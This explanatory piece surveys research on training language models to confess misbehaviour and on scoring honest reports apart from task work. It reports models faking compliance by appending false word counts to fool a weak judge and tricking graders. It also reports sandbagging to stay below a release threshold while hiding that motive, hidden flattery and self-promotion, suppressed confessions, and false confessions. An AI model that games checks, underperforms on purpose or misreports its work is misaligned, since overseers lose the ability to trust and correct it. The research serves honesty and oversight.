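Yang and colleagues recommend scoring an agent's report of finished work separately from the work itself. A grader could compare three reports of the same work: one overstated, one accurate and one overly hedged. All three should earn the same credit for the task but different scores for reporting. The hedged report matters because an agent can avoid false claims by saying as little as possible.

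OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a related method. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers, a system message prompts it for a confession. The model lists the instructions it should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep its reward for the answer and earn a second reward for admitting that it cheated.

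OpenAI tested the method on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases. That figure includes cases in which it behaved well in the total. If it had misbehaved in 20 percent of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess about 22 percent of its misbehaviour.

In one experiment, a model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and a weaker model that was bad at counting judged the results. The first model learned to display compliance by putting the required number after a sentence, such as "(12)", even when the sentence had a different number of words. The judge increasingly accepted wrong answers. It also judged the first model's confessions, yet these became more honest, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

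*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this with an example. If a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming task and a 50 percent chance of tricking the grader, tricking the grader earns more reward. Suppose the model also has a 50 percent chance of getting away with a false confession. Telling the truth earns more if the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time. Convincing the judge should be easy, because the model can point to exactly what it did wrong.

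Their results from a newer training run are mixed. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say that it had failed an instruction as a result, and less likely to say only that it was unsure. That could reflect a more thorough review of its work rather than greater honesty. Confessions seemed to get worse on a test in which models may deliberately underperform because a high score would prevent their release. The model often admitted that it had given wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to keep its score low enough for release.

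Barak and colleagues also gave confessions to monitors that look for hidden influences on a model's answers, such as a hint. These monitors often did worse than ones that read the chain of thought, though adding the confession sometimes helped. A confession covers what developers thought to ask about, whereas a chain of thought can reveal a problem they hadn't anticipated.

*Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* raises an objection about confessions that report nothing wrong. A judge can easily verify a specific admission, but to verify "this is fine" it has to check the whole answer. If a model can predict which false assurances the judge will accept, honesty is no longer the easiest way to earn the reward. According to the same source, confessions will probably help while models are bad at predicting this.

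Models can also learn to report hidden aims when questioned. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on conversations in which a model answers a factual question, lying half the time, and then truthfully says whether it lied. Questioning the trained models about their hidden objectives gave an F1 score of 0.98, while a model without this training lied and scored 0. But Chaurasia, Tan and Li report in *off policy honesty training generalizes better than on* that the method also makes models give more wrong answers to similar factual questions.

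Training can also suppress confessions, as in *AuditBench* (2026), where models with hidden behaviours such as flattery or self-promotion admitted them less often after training against confession. Some models admit to things they were never taught to do. In *Did you lie?* (2026), an ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed to four such behaviours, including inventing citations, on 17.5 to 20 percent of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5 percent. The same confession can therefore be much weaker evidence from one model than from another.
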